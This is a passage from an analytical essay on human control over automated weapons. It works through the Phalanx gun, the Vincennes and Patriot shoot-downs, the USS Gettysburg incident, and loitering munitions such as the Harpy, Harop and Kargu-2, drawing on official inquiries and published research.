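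In 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri accidentally shot down an American A-6 during an exercise, even though the ship's Phalanx gun was in manual mode. The A-6 was towing a target, but Phalanx locked on to the aircraft instead, and the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the aircraft had left the danger area. The crew survived.

In the best-known recent case, which went as intended, the destroyer USS Gravely reportedly used Phalanx in January 2024 against a cruise missile that the Houthis had fired from Yemen. CNN, citing American officials, reported that the missile had come within a mile of the ship. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers a mile in about five seconds, so people on board must have made nearly all their decisions about it earlier. The fact that the gun fired does not show whether someone pressed a button or had set it to automatic, which is Watts's difficulty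 again.

### Nominal supervision or earlier judgment?

Bode and Watts argue that an operator often has only nominal control when a system is in automatic mode. They want the operator to understand how the system picks targets, understand the situation, and be able to question the system's choice at the time of the attack. They consider control at that moment decisive and do not accept control during design or planning as a substitute.

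Galluch thinks the crew never gives up the decision to fire. Even when the computer fires, he says, the aim is to have "a conscious decision to fire a weapon", made when the captain approves and activates the rule. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots takes a similar view of some systems. In a 2020 paper quoted by Bode and Watts, it says that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to stay within meaningful human control because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, shoot at munitions, and let a person override them.

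The critics and defenders are partly talking about different kinds of control. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) divides effective control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict what it will do and the ability to correct it when it does something else. The critics show that people have little ability to correct a system at these speeds, but the defenders could also be right that people can predict its behavior well.

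The critics' conclusion follows only if people cannot notice a mistake and act on it before the gun fires. That is obviously true for a fast missile seen late, but for a slow one seen at 20 kilometres it depends on whether anyone is watching and has information the software lacks. The critics must also assume that control requires someone to consider each attack separately. Bode and Watts quote with approval the demand that people deliberate about a target before "any and every attack". Taken literally, this would forbid a ship to defend itself automatically against a missile that arrives faster than anyone can deliberate, even when nothing else is in the sky. That seems to be a fault in the demand, since it is hard to say what deliberation would have added.

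The defenders' argument depends on more conditions than they usually admit. The criteria must be narrow enough that almost nothing except a weapon can meet them. Very few civilian objects fly straight at a warship at 900 metres a second, but many aircraft fly at 200. The people who set the criteria must understand what else could meet them, and apparently nobody realised that Missouri's chaff could. They also need good information. An article on the naval website CIMSEC argues that American ships lacked environmental data that would affect any air-defence engagement when they came under fire in the Red Sea, although the Navy had finished the tools to provide it years before.

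The surroundings must also stay as the crew assumed for as long as the automatic mode is on. This condition is easy to overlook because people concentrate on the seconds before impact. If a captain activates a rule at noon and the gun fires at six, the last human decision came six hours earlier, and an airliner or a friendly helicopter may have arrived since. Galluch's habit of keeping the rules inactive until he expects a fight therefore matters more to the defence than the override does. Even the tests with the key turned off show only how the rules behave in peacetime traffic, as *Army of None* concedes, and an enemy will look for whatever they fail to cover.

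Supporters of automatic fire have the better case when a warship is under missile attack in open water, the system's criteria are set for fast incoming objects, and the crew switches the mode off afterwards. Their case is weaker when it relies on the crew's ability to override the system. A supervisor is unlikely to stop the first mistaken burst from a gun that fires within seconds, but may well stop the next one. Scharre ties the damage a system can do to the time before someone corrects it, and stopping the second burst is valuable because it limits that damage, but it does little to protect anyone in the path of the first.

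The US Army took a land-based version of Phalanx to Iraq as early as 2005 to shoot down rockets and mortar shells, and used it to protect the Green Zone in the middle of Baghdad. The targets were as plainly military as any at sea, but the rounds that missed them flew over a city. The Army's version therefore fires ammunition that destroys itself in the air, a need someone had to foresee long before any crew switched the gun on.

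## What went wrong when people supervised air defence systems?

Air defence crews have several times shot down an airliner or a friendly aircraft, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of these mistakes almost second by second. The inquiries are probably the best evidence on how people supervise such weapons under pressure, but they are a skewed sample because they leave out the cases where a crew correctly held its fire.

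### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield, and climbed towards the ship along a recognised air corridor. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded its radar measurements and the buttons the crew pressed. The timeline below comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

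| Time (UTC) | Distance in nautical miles and height, as Aegis recorded them | On the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet | The crew labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | Radio warnings begin |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its commander that it means to fire at 20 miles |
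| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports that the aircraft is descending follow shortly |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 miles, above 12,000 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

All 290 people on board died. Bode and Watts give four minutes between the airliner's first appearance on radar and the decision to fire, but the inquiry's figure is seven minutes and five seconds. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible threat from the air for roughly four of those minutes. He spent most of that time on the gun battle, with one gun out of action and the ship heeling in a full-rudder turn at 30 knots. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

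The crew began by labelling the aircraft an assumed enemy, because standing orders from the regional command told ships to treat every aircraft coming out of Iran that way. Then an operator queried the aircraft's transponder, a device that replies with an identifying code, and saw a military code that Iranian F-14s used. The airliner never sent that code. The operator had left his equipment listening at the distance of the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from it, so he probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis recorded only the airliner's real code. One officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

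In the last minute a sailor repeatedly reported over the internal circuit, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. His console would have shown it climbing. The officer Rogers relied on for air defence had the same figures but passed the reports on without checking them. Rogers could not check at a glance because the large screens he was watching did not display altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor had experienced "scenario fulfillment", meaning he was sure he was watching an attack and unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The inquiry traced one of these memories to the falling aircraft's altitude half a minute after the missiles struck it.

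Another explanation is that the crew confused two track numbers. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that the frigate USS Sides was using for it. The old number went to an American naval jet far away. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told, correctly, that it was descending at 450 knots. A Naval Postgraduate School paper, *The Vicennes incident*, explores the swapped numbers as one possible cause of the confusion. The inquiry ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but that is a different mistake from asking about the old number. Its timeline also shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when the jet was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed some of the crew remembered for the airliner. But the ship's system dropped that track about forty seconds later,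 apparently before the reports of descent in the final minute. The old number may explain the wrong speed, but it hardly explains why a man kept repeating a wrong altitude, mile after mile, when a display beside him showed the right one.

About 18 miles away, the captain of the Sides, David Carlson, was following the same aircraft without Aegis. He judged it no threat because it would pass well clear of his ship, it was emitting no fighter radar signals, and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. As the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* puts it, the track "had not behaved like a combat aircraft". Carlson's situation was easier than that of the Vincennes crew, since the airliner was not heading for the Sides and he was not in the middle of a gunfight. But according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave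 the Vincennes a better picture, when in fact the Aegis data supported his assessment.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He thought an aircraft that came from a military airfield, closed on the ship during a battle and ignored warnings would have looked hostile at any altitude. If Crowe was right, the misreading on the Vincennes mattered less than others' earlier decisions, such as the order to assume that Iranian tracks were hostile and the rules, rewritten after the attack on USS Stark, under which captains were not to wait for the first shot. The inquiry found nobody culpable, but it concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his ship's own system.

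### Two Patriot shoot-downs in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Like Aegis, it can wait for an operator's approval (semi-automatic mode) or fire unless someone stops it (automatic mode). Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, learned from one of its engineers that they had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space (*Patriot Wars*, 2017). Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Scud missiles that arrived too fast for manual control.

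On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile killed both crew members of a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer classified objects partly by their flight path, and its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover many models from around the world. A Tornado coming down to land met them. An encrypted transponder reply would have prevented the classification, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery could have tried a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United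 States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

The screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire. FlightGlobal adds that they were newly trained and were watching up to 50 tracks. *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an article in the Australian Army's The Cove, gives three minutes between the classification and the Tornado's destruction, which would leave more than a minute to decide even after allowing for the flight of the crew's own missile. The British board is the better authority because it had witness statements from both countries. It also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the US Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system, and waiting might have killed them if the object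 had really been a missile.

In response, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, unable to fire until someone made them ready. Then electromagnetic interference caused a radar to show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, readying a launcher was enough to fire it, and a missile launched immediately. In Hawley's reconstruction, it flew to where the false target should have been, searched with its own seeker, and found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot died.

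The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls behind the Patriot incidents. The encrypted identification system worked very poorly, as many exercises had already shown. Air defence units did not share a common picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. The coalition flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles.

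Those numbers show how easily a crew can trust such a system too much. Two mistaken shoot-downs in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, and not every sortie came near a Patriot. But Hawley counts eleven engagements in all, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. A crew who had watched the system handle friendly aircraft correctly day after day had good reason to trust it in general. But they only had to make a decision when it showed a missile, which was rare, and they had much less reason to trust it then.

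The Board wanted more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley agrees that crews need better training but doubts that supervision can ever be dependable. The general who asked for his help described a crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people watch poorly when nothing happens and need time to understand what is going on when something does. He considers a system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules on human control. After 1991 the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley had warned of the danger in a 1992 paper, so his account is in part a defence of his own work, but a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

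### What changed afterwards

After the second shoot-down, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each shot. That made another such mistake unlikely, but a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission. Hawley judges that the order took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

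The Army also added checks to the process for deciding to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that aircraft test their transponders with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning come on for every kind of transponder failure.

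Hawley saw less change in the areas he thought most important. Training had not become much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made errors like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. His evidence for this is his own observation, which ends in 2017.

### Missing information and USS Gettysburg

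In two later airliner disasters, missing information seems to have mattered more than automation. On 17 July 2014, a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The launcher was apparently working without the separate radar and command vehicles that normally give a Buk crew a wider view of the sky. On 8 January 2020, the crew of an Iranian Tor-M1 shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran. According to Iran, the crew had not properly realigned the launcher after moving it, so the airliner seemed to be coming from a different direction. Iran also said the operator fired without an answer from the command post.

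The cruiser USS Gettysburg had far more equipment than either, but its crew still lacked a reliable picture of the airspace. In December 2024, after a day of strikes and Houthi counter-attacks in the Red Sea, the crew mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired two missiles at them. Both aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed a plane's length or two behind the other jet.

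Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the Navy's investigation into how the USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18. The data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had failed for about three hours that evening, and the identification system had been failing on and off for weeks. Observers on the Gettysburg thought that all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew tagged two jets as "unknown". TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew on watch did not know the identification system was down. Until shortly before the shots, the ship had also restricted its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land.

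The ship fired the two missiles within about a minute of each other, and nobody stopped the second. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain, an officer on duty who could have ordered a ceasefire, did not do so for almost five minutes. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given the information he had, and "neither responsible nor prudent". They also found that the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command lists a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes, meaning the captain's subordinates did not challenge him firmly enough. The Navy discovered that the identification fault affected ships across the fleet. TWZ reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis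 software faults and begun 15 training initiatives.

### Would a simple rule have helped?

The Vincennes crew departed from correct data, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification. An instruction to trust the system might have saved Flight 655, but the Patriot crew was already following such an instruction. An instruction to keep a human in the loop would have saved neither aircraft, because a human was already in the loop in both cases. Firing from the Vincennes took several deliberate acts by different people, and one officer pressed "engage" several times without effect because he had not first selected a weapon. Of these four shoot-downs by American crews, the 2003 shoot-down of the F/A-18 is the one that requiring a person to approve the shot would most plausibly have prevented, since nobody had meant to fire.

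Whether a crew can catch a machine's error also depends on what kind of error it is. Aegis measured the airliner's height and speed correctly, but it could not tell an Airbus from a fighter, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised that it could. Patriot seems to have tracked the Tornado well enough and then applied a bad rule to the track. In the F/A-18's case the track itself was false. An alert crew can sometimes catch a bad rule by looking at the measurements behind it, but to catch a false measurement they need another sensor or a report from someone else. The Patriot crew had poor access to such reports, the Gettysburg's sources were failing, and the Vincennes never received the report Carlson could have sent.

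Several of these crews also treated the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility. Flight 655 did not answer radio warnings, and the Tornado returned no code. A missing reply is good evidence that an aircraft is hostile only if friendly and civilian aircraft nearly always reply. The Defense Science Board found that friendly transponders often failed to reply, and the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry thought the airliner's pilot, busy with the climb and two control centres, was probably not listening to the distress frequency. Relying on a machine's silence instead of checking is one form of automation bias, which psychologists have also studied in the laboratory.

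### Is "human error" the wrong name?

Bode and Watts argue that automation has left operators with roles that are minimal yet impossibly complex, and that when something goes wrong, people blame human error because that is more comfortable than examining the automation. The early coverage of Flight 655 fits this account. Time's *Blaming men not machines* reported, based on leaks, that investigators had cleared Aegis and faulted the sailors who misread it. The F/A-18 case also fits, since an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unjust because the officer had done what the Army trained him to do and the board was judging him with hindsight.

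The argument is strongest for Patriot. Long before the crews came on duty, other people had set broad criteria for identifying missiles, shortened the training, and built a system in which an order to make a launcher ready could also fire it. The officer who gave that order either did not know or did not remember what it would do. He made a mistake, but reprimanding him would have left the conditions that led to it in place for the next officer.

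It fits the Vincennes less well. The crew were identifying the aircraft, assessing it and working through the firing sequence largely by hand, in the middle of a gunfight, so automation had not reduced them to passive supervisors. More automation of the right kind might have helped, such as an arrow on the main screen showing whether the aircraft was climbing, and Crowe recommended considering a display of that sort. Bode and Watts are right that the way people and machine worked together was at fault, but this does not show that the machine had taken over too much. The official findings excused the sailors, held Iran partly responsible, and proposed changes to the displays.

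"Human error" is also an accurate but incomplete description. A sailor reported a descent that his console contradicted, and an officer could have checked the report with one look. The term misleads when people apply it only to those operating the weapons, because people also made the decisions that made these crews likely to fail. The Gettysburg investigation partly acknowledged this. It held the captain responsible, but Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote when signing off on it that he himself had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

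## What does a loitering munition decide that a missile does not?

A crew can launch a Harpy, the Israeli loitering munition that searches for air-defence radars, without a target on its screen. The crew believes that enemy radars are operating somewhere in an area and sends the weapon to look for one. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg misjudged the aircraft they fired at, but they had those aircraft on their screens.

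Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* traces these weapons to the threat that radar-guided missile batteries posed to jet aircraft. Such batteries shot down more than 200 American aircraft in Vietnam. The Americans responded with "Wild Weasel" flights, in which one aircraft provoked a battery into revealing itself so that others could attack it. A loitering munition can both search for a battery and attack it without risking a pilot.

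### HARM and Harpy

HARM, an American missile fired from aircraft, also homes in on the signals of air-defence radars. According to Scharre and Horowitz, it has a range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it flies for about four and a half minutes. They give the Harpy a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, which means at least 2.7 hours in the air. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) gives nine hours, the figure the Harpy's manufacturer now advertises.

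Scharre and Horowitz base their main argument on this difference. A HARM is useful only if the crew already knows of a radar to fire it at, because it cannot search a wide area and soon runs out of fuel if it finds nothing in front of it. The crew therefore normally chooses a radar before firing. A crew can launch a Harpy without having any particular radar or location in mind.

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes how the Harpy can also go back to circling if the radar switches off and it aborts its attack. The radar crew then risks another attack if it switches the radar back on before the Harpy runs out of fuel.

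In *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), Scharre argues that the key difference between the two weapons is how people intend to use them and what the operator has decided at launch. Their seekers may work in much the same way, he notes, although the Harpy's probably has a wider view. He gives the example of an American bomb that scatters small munitions, each of which attacks a hot object beneath it, such as a vehicle's engine. A pilot who sees a group of tanks and drops the bomb on them has chosen the targets, even though nobody knows which munition will hit which tank. If the pilot dropped it blindly over open country, the bomb would be selecting the targets itself.

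This seems the right place to draw the line, but the argument from usefulness only describes what a sensible crew would do, and a crew could still fire a HARM on a hunch. A short flight doesn't guarantee a known target either, since the Tomahawk anti-ship missile searched for ships during a flight of about half an hour. If the classification depends on what the operator had in mind, nobody can determine it by examining the weapon.

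Federico Borsari, writing for the think tank CEPA, would instead draw the line between the Harpy and self-learning weapons, which he says nobody has been shown to have used in battle. He argues that the Harpy's behaviour remains predictable because a person selects the area and the radio frequencies beforehand, and the weapon cannot learn or change those rules. In the second part of his 2014 article, Scharre rejects a similar definition based on a machine's complexity. People tend to stop calling a machine intelligent once it works, so the line would keep moving. Simple machines can also do serious harm, as the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 showed.

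As Borsari argues, a Harpy will not switch to a new kind of target in flight. The crew that launches it can therefore predict what kind of object it will attack, but not which one, when, or who will be near the target. This uncertainty grows with the area the weapon searches.

### How much ground a search covers

Suppose a crew fires a missile at a ship 110 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile takes about six minutes to arrive. A ship moving at 15 metres a second can travel 5.5 kilometres in that time, in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 95 square kilometres (π × 5.5²).

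Now suppose the crew instead launches a munition that flies for two hours at 50 metres a second, close to the Harpy's speed. It travels 360 kilometres. If its sensor covers a strip 3 kilometres wide and it never passes over the same area twice, it searches 1,080 square kilometres, roughly the land area of Hong Kong. The last row of the table uses an illustrative density of one other vessel per 50 square kilometres.

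| | Missile fired at a known ship | Munition searching an area |
|---|---|---|
| Time in flight | about 6 minutes | 2 hours |
| Distance flown | 110 km | 360 km |
| Area | about 95 sq km | about 1,080 sq km |
| Other vessels in that area | about 2 | about 22 |

The munition's area is about eleven times as large as the missile's, and its crew probably knows less about each part of it. The missile's crew recently detected a ship in the middle of their circle, and whatever detected it probably picked up nearby vessels too. They can try to identify the two other vessels before firing. The munition's crew would have 22 vessels to identify, and may never have looked at most of the area.

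Whatever they do learn also goes out of date. A vessel moving at 15 metres a second can reach the missile's circle in six minutes only if it starts within 5.5 kilometres of the edge. In two hours it can travel 108 kilometres, so a ferry that was still in port at launch could be in the search area when the munition passes over. If the munition flew for nine hours at the same speed, it would cover up to about 4,900 square kilometres, and by the end a survey made at launch would be a very poor guide to who was there.

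These figures overstate the danger from a Harpy in one respect, because it ignores any vessel or vehicle that does not emit a matching radar signal. Few civilian objects emit a signal like that of an air-defence radar. But a narrow target profile only reduces the risk of attacking the wrong kind of object. It does not protect people near a real target, and the larger the search area and the longer the flight, the less the crew knows about those people.

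Target profiles are also expanding beyond radars. On ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz says developers can now train software on images of targets such as Russian tanks, and put it on a loitering munition that flies to an area and looks for them. The division of work is the same as with the Harpy, but a tank seen from above in poor light is probably easier to misidentify than an air-defence radar's signal.

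Brookings compares anti-radar loitering munitions to airborne mines because both wait for something that matches a set of characteristics. The people who lay a mine do not know what will set it off, but they generally know where it is, whereas the Harpy's crew knows neither the particular target nor the exact place of the attack. However, a Harpy can threaten an area only until its fuel runs out, while a mine may remain dangerous for decades.

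### Returning the choice to an operator

In 2014, Scharre asked why so few weapons like the Harpy existed if they were so useful. The technology was decades old and not especially sophisticated. He found only one other weapon in service that selected its own targets with nobody able to intervene, a sea mine that releases a torpedo when a ship passes.

Scharre answers that armed forces have practical reasons to keep a person connected to the weapon. A person can stop it from hitting friendly troops or civilians, or from wasting an expensive munition on nothing. In the 1990s the United States developed a munition that would search for ground targets on its own, but never deployed it, and the version in development when Scharre wrote put a person back in the loop. He saw no clear trend towards weapons that choose targets alone. But he expected jamming to make armed forces choose, because when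 they lose the link to a weapon they must either restrict it to targets that people have already chosen or let it find its own.

Israel's Harop, a successor to the Harpy, flies by itself to a holding area and circles there. An operator then uses a communications link to direct it towards a possible target, examine the target on video, and order the attack. The operator can also call the attack off and try again with the same munition.

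A Harop's crew, like a Harpy's, can launch without knowing what they will attack, but someone later chooses the particular target while looking at it. A munition that flies at 50 metres a second and starts its attack 2 kilometres away hits 40 seconds after that choice. The last human decision therefore comes less than a minute before impact, whereas with a Harpy it might come hours before. Scharre and Horowitz used "loitering munition" for weapons that select their own targets, but the term now also covers weapons whose targets a person selects, so it no longer indicates who chooses.

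The American Switchblade 300 is small enough for a soldier to carry and flies for about 15 minutes. A marketing executive at AeroVironment, its manufacturer, said the operator chooses what the camera looks at and the onboard computer does the flying. Once the operator designates a target, the Switchblade follows it even if it moves.

Operators of Russia's Lancet also pick the object on video, often after a separate reconnaissance drone has found it. That gives them a second look at a target that someone else has reported. (Some drones in Ukraine now use machine vision to finish an attack when the video link fails.)

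The Mini Harpy, a newer Israeli weapon, combines the two approaches. It can reportedly find and attack an emitting radar by itself, while an operator uses its camera to guide it to targets that do not emit. This division makes sense if a radar's signal is better evidence of a military target than a picture is, though neither reveals everything around the target.

An operator watching a video can still make a bad decision. Bode and Watts observe that advertisements tend to show operators working in calm, tidy surroundings, while a soldier who launches a munition from a backpack may be under fire. The camera shows only part of the scene, and the operator may accept a target the system suggests without properly checking it. An operator with two minutes of flight left and a doubtful target on the screen also has a reason to attack, because the munition will soon be lost either way. Deciding in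 advance what happens to an unused munition can reduce that pressure. The Harpy NG, a later version of the Harpy, can be set to come down in a chosen area if it does not find its target, but it can also be set to attack a secondary one.

### A study of 24 loitering munitions

Bode and Watts compiled their catalogue of 24 loitering munitions from manufacturers' brochures, government statements, press reports, other researchers' databases and social media, as they had their earlier catalogue of air defence systems. The munitions come from companies in ten countries. Eight of the munitions are Israeli and four are American. At least 16 states have acquired at least one of the 24.

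The researchers chose weapons from well-known and newer producers, including some used in combat and several that never entered service. They left out Iranian weapons such as the Shahed-136, partly because information was scarce and partly because it was unclear whether these weapons counted as loitering munitions. The Shahed-136 mainly flies to coordinates that someone has entered, so it is a poor example of a weapon that searches for targets. The proportions in the catalogue therefore apply only to these 24 weapons.

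Bode and Watts classify 13 of the 24 loitering munitions as mainly for attacking soldiers and unarmoured vehicles. Fourteen can carry a fragmentation warhead designed for use against people, and manufacturers or others advertise 18 for use in populated areas. The early Harpy, by contrast, attacked only radars, which rarely stop being military objects. A soldier may surrender or be wounded, and a civilian may look much like a fighter.

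In a summary on a Red Cross blog, Bode and Watts describe the 14 as having "anti-personnel target profiles". That is misleading, because the full study identifies the 14 by their warheads, and a weapon whose warhead can kill people may not have a sensor that can pick them out. With a Switchblade, the operator normally picks them out.

The study is most useful on the difference between what a munition can do and how people use it. All 24 munitions seem able to do at least some of their own navigation. Manufacturers or commentators describe at least eight as having software that recognises targets or objects, though Bode and Watts could not verify this. Yet most of the manufacturers say that a person must approve each attack, and a majority of the munitions reportedly let the operator abort. The researchers call abilities that go unused "latent", but they could not establish whether any force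 had used them, because they did not know the rules under which crews operate. A manufacturer may also call a weapon autonomous when it only corrects its course towards a target that a person has identified.

Even an unused ability matters, because a change of orders or software might be enough to put it to use. AeroVironment's chief executive has said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today".

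Bode and Watts go further and argue that automation in loitering munitions already seems to have reduced the quality of human control, partly because the target is unclear at launch and the attack could occur anywhere within the weapon's range. That range is up to 50 kilometres for the anti-personnel and anti-armour types. A munition with a 50-kilometre range could reach about 7,850 square kilometres, but in a short flight it would search only a small part of that area. A 15-minute flight at 50 metres a second with a 3-kilometre-wide view covers 135 square kilometres. More importantly, uncertainty at launch does little harm if a person later chooses the target on video and can still abort the attack.

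Whether control has fallen also depends on which weapon the loitering munition is compared with. Brookings notes that soldiers can use a Switchblade alongside mortars. A mortar crew often cannot see the target and cannot call back a shell, so a soldier who watches the target on a Switchblade's video has more control than the crew. Control is clearly lower with a Harpy than with a HARM fired at a known radar. For munitions with an operator, the study shows that control could fall quickly but does not show that it already has.

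### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries a warhead, flies for up to 30 minutes and has a range of 10 kilometres. In March 2020, during Libya's civil war, forces allied with the Government of National Accord in Tripoli attacked retreating fighters and supply convoys loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN panel of experts described the attack in one paragraph of a report more than 500 pages long.

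The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions, had hunted down and "remotely engaged" the convoys. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Many news reports presented this as the first time a machine had hunted people on its own initiative.

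As Bode and Watts point out, the panel did not state outright that the Kargu-2 was operating autonomously during the attack, or that its strikes killed anyone. The panel mentioned significant casualties, but the attack involved several kinds of weapon. The phrase about programming could describe how someone had set the weapons for this attack, or only what they were able to do. Borsari adds that the panel could not provide evidence of autonomous use.

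STM, the manufacturer, denied it. Its chief executive said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button". But the company had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", and it dropped the word "autonomous" from its description of the drone after the UN report. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed the description without changing the drone.

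The earlier advertising is weaker evidence of autonomy than it sounds. A promotional video from 2018 described a mode in which the drone would "autonomously fire-and-forget" after someone entered the target's coordinates, which would make it no more autonomous than a satellite-guided bomb. But the video also showed the drone appearing to identify a parked pick-up truck before hitting it, so it does not establish what the Kargu-2 could do.

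In 2023, an unnamed engineer who had worked on the Kargu also told Borsari that it is not programmed to attack without human supervision. This is evidence against the idea that the weapon was designed to attack on its own, but the engineer was describing the design, not the attack in Libya. Autonomous use in Libya therefore seems possible but unproven. If the weapon had several modes, wreckage would not show which one was used. Investigators would need the drone's records or a credible account from the people who launched it.

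They would also need to know the crew's orders. If a commander had already found a particular convoy and sent the Kargu-2s after it, the drones might be semi-autonomous under the American definition even if they picked out the individual vehicles without a radio link, because the convoy could count as a specific target group. If the orders were to attack any vehicle on a stretch of road, the same drones with the same software would have been selecting their own targets.

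## Who chooses the target when a drone completes the attack itself?

The UN panel could not establish whether the Kargu-2 picked its own targets in Libya. The evidence from Ukraine is better, because reporters have sat with drone crews and investigators have examined drones that failed to explode. Drones in that war complete attacks by themselves in three ways. Most often, a pilot marks an object and the drone follows it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. With some drones, software also highlights possible targets and the pilot picks one. Both armies have also tested drones that look for a target and attack it with no link to an operator.

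The word "autonomous" does little to distinguish these. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the Ukrainian military uses it interchangeably with "unmanned". In December 2024, for instance, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small flying drones and no infantry, but people operated the machines remotely.

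### The pilot marks an object

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack near the occupied village of Borysivka. A surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses. Another pilot attacked twice with ordinary drones, but Russian jamming stopped both. A pilot called Lipa then used a Bumblebee, a drone that can finish an attack on its own. His navigator compared the camera's picture with a digital map and agreed they had found the right building. Lipa locked on and flipped a switch. The drone lost contact with him on the way down but still hit the building. It was unclear whether the strike harmed any soldiers.

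People chose the target here, and the machine only steered. It worked like a Maverick missile locked on before launch, except that the crew could look around before committing to a target. But all they knew about the building was that there were signs someone had moved in.

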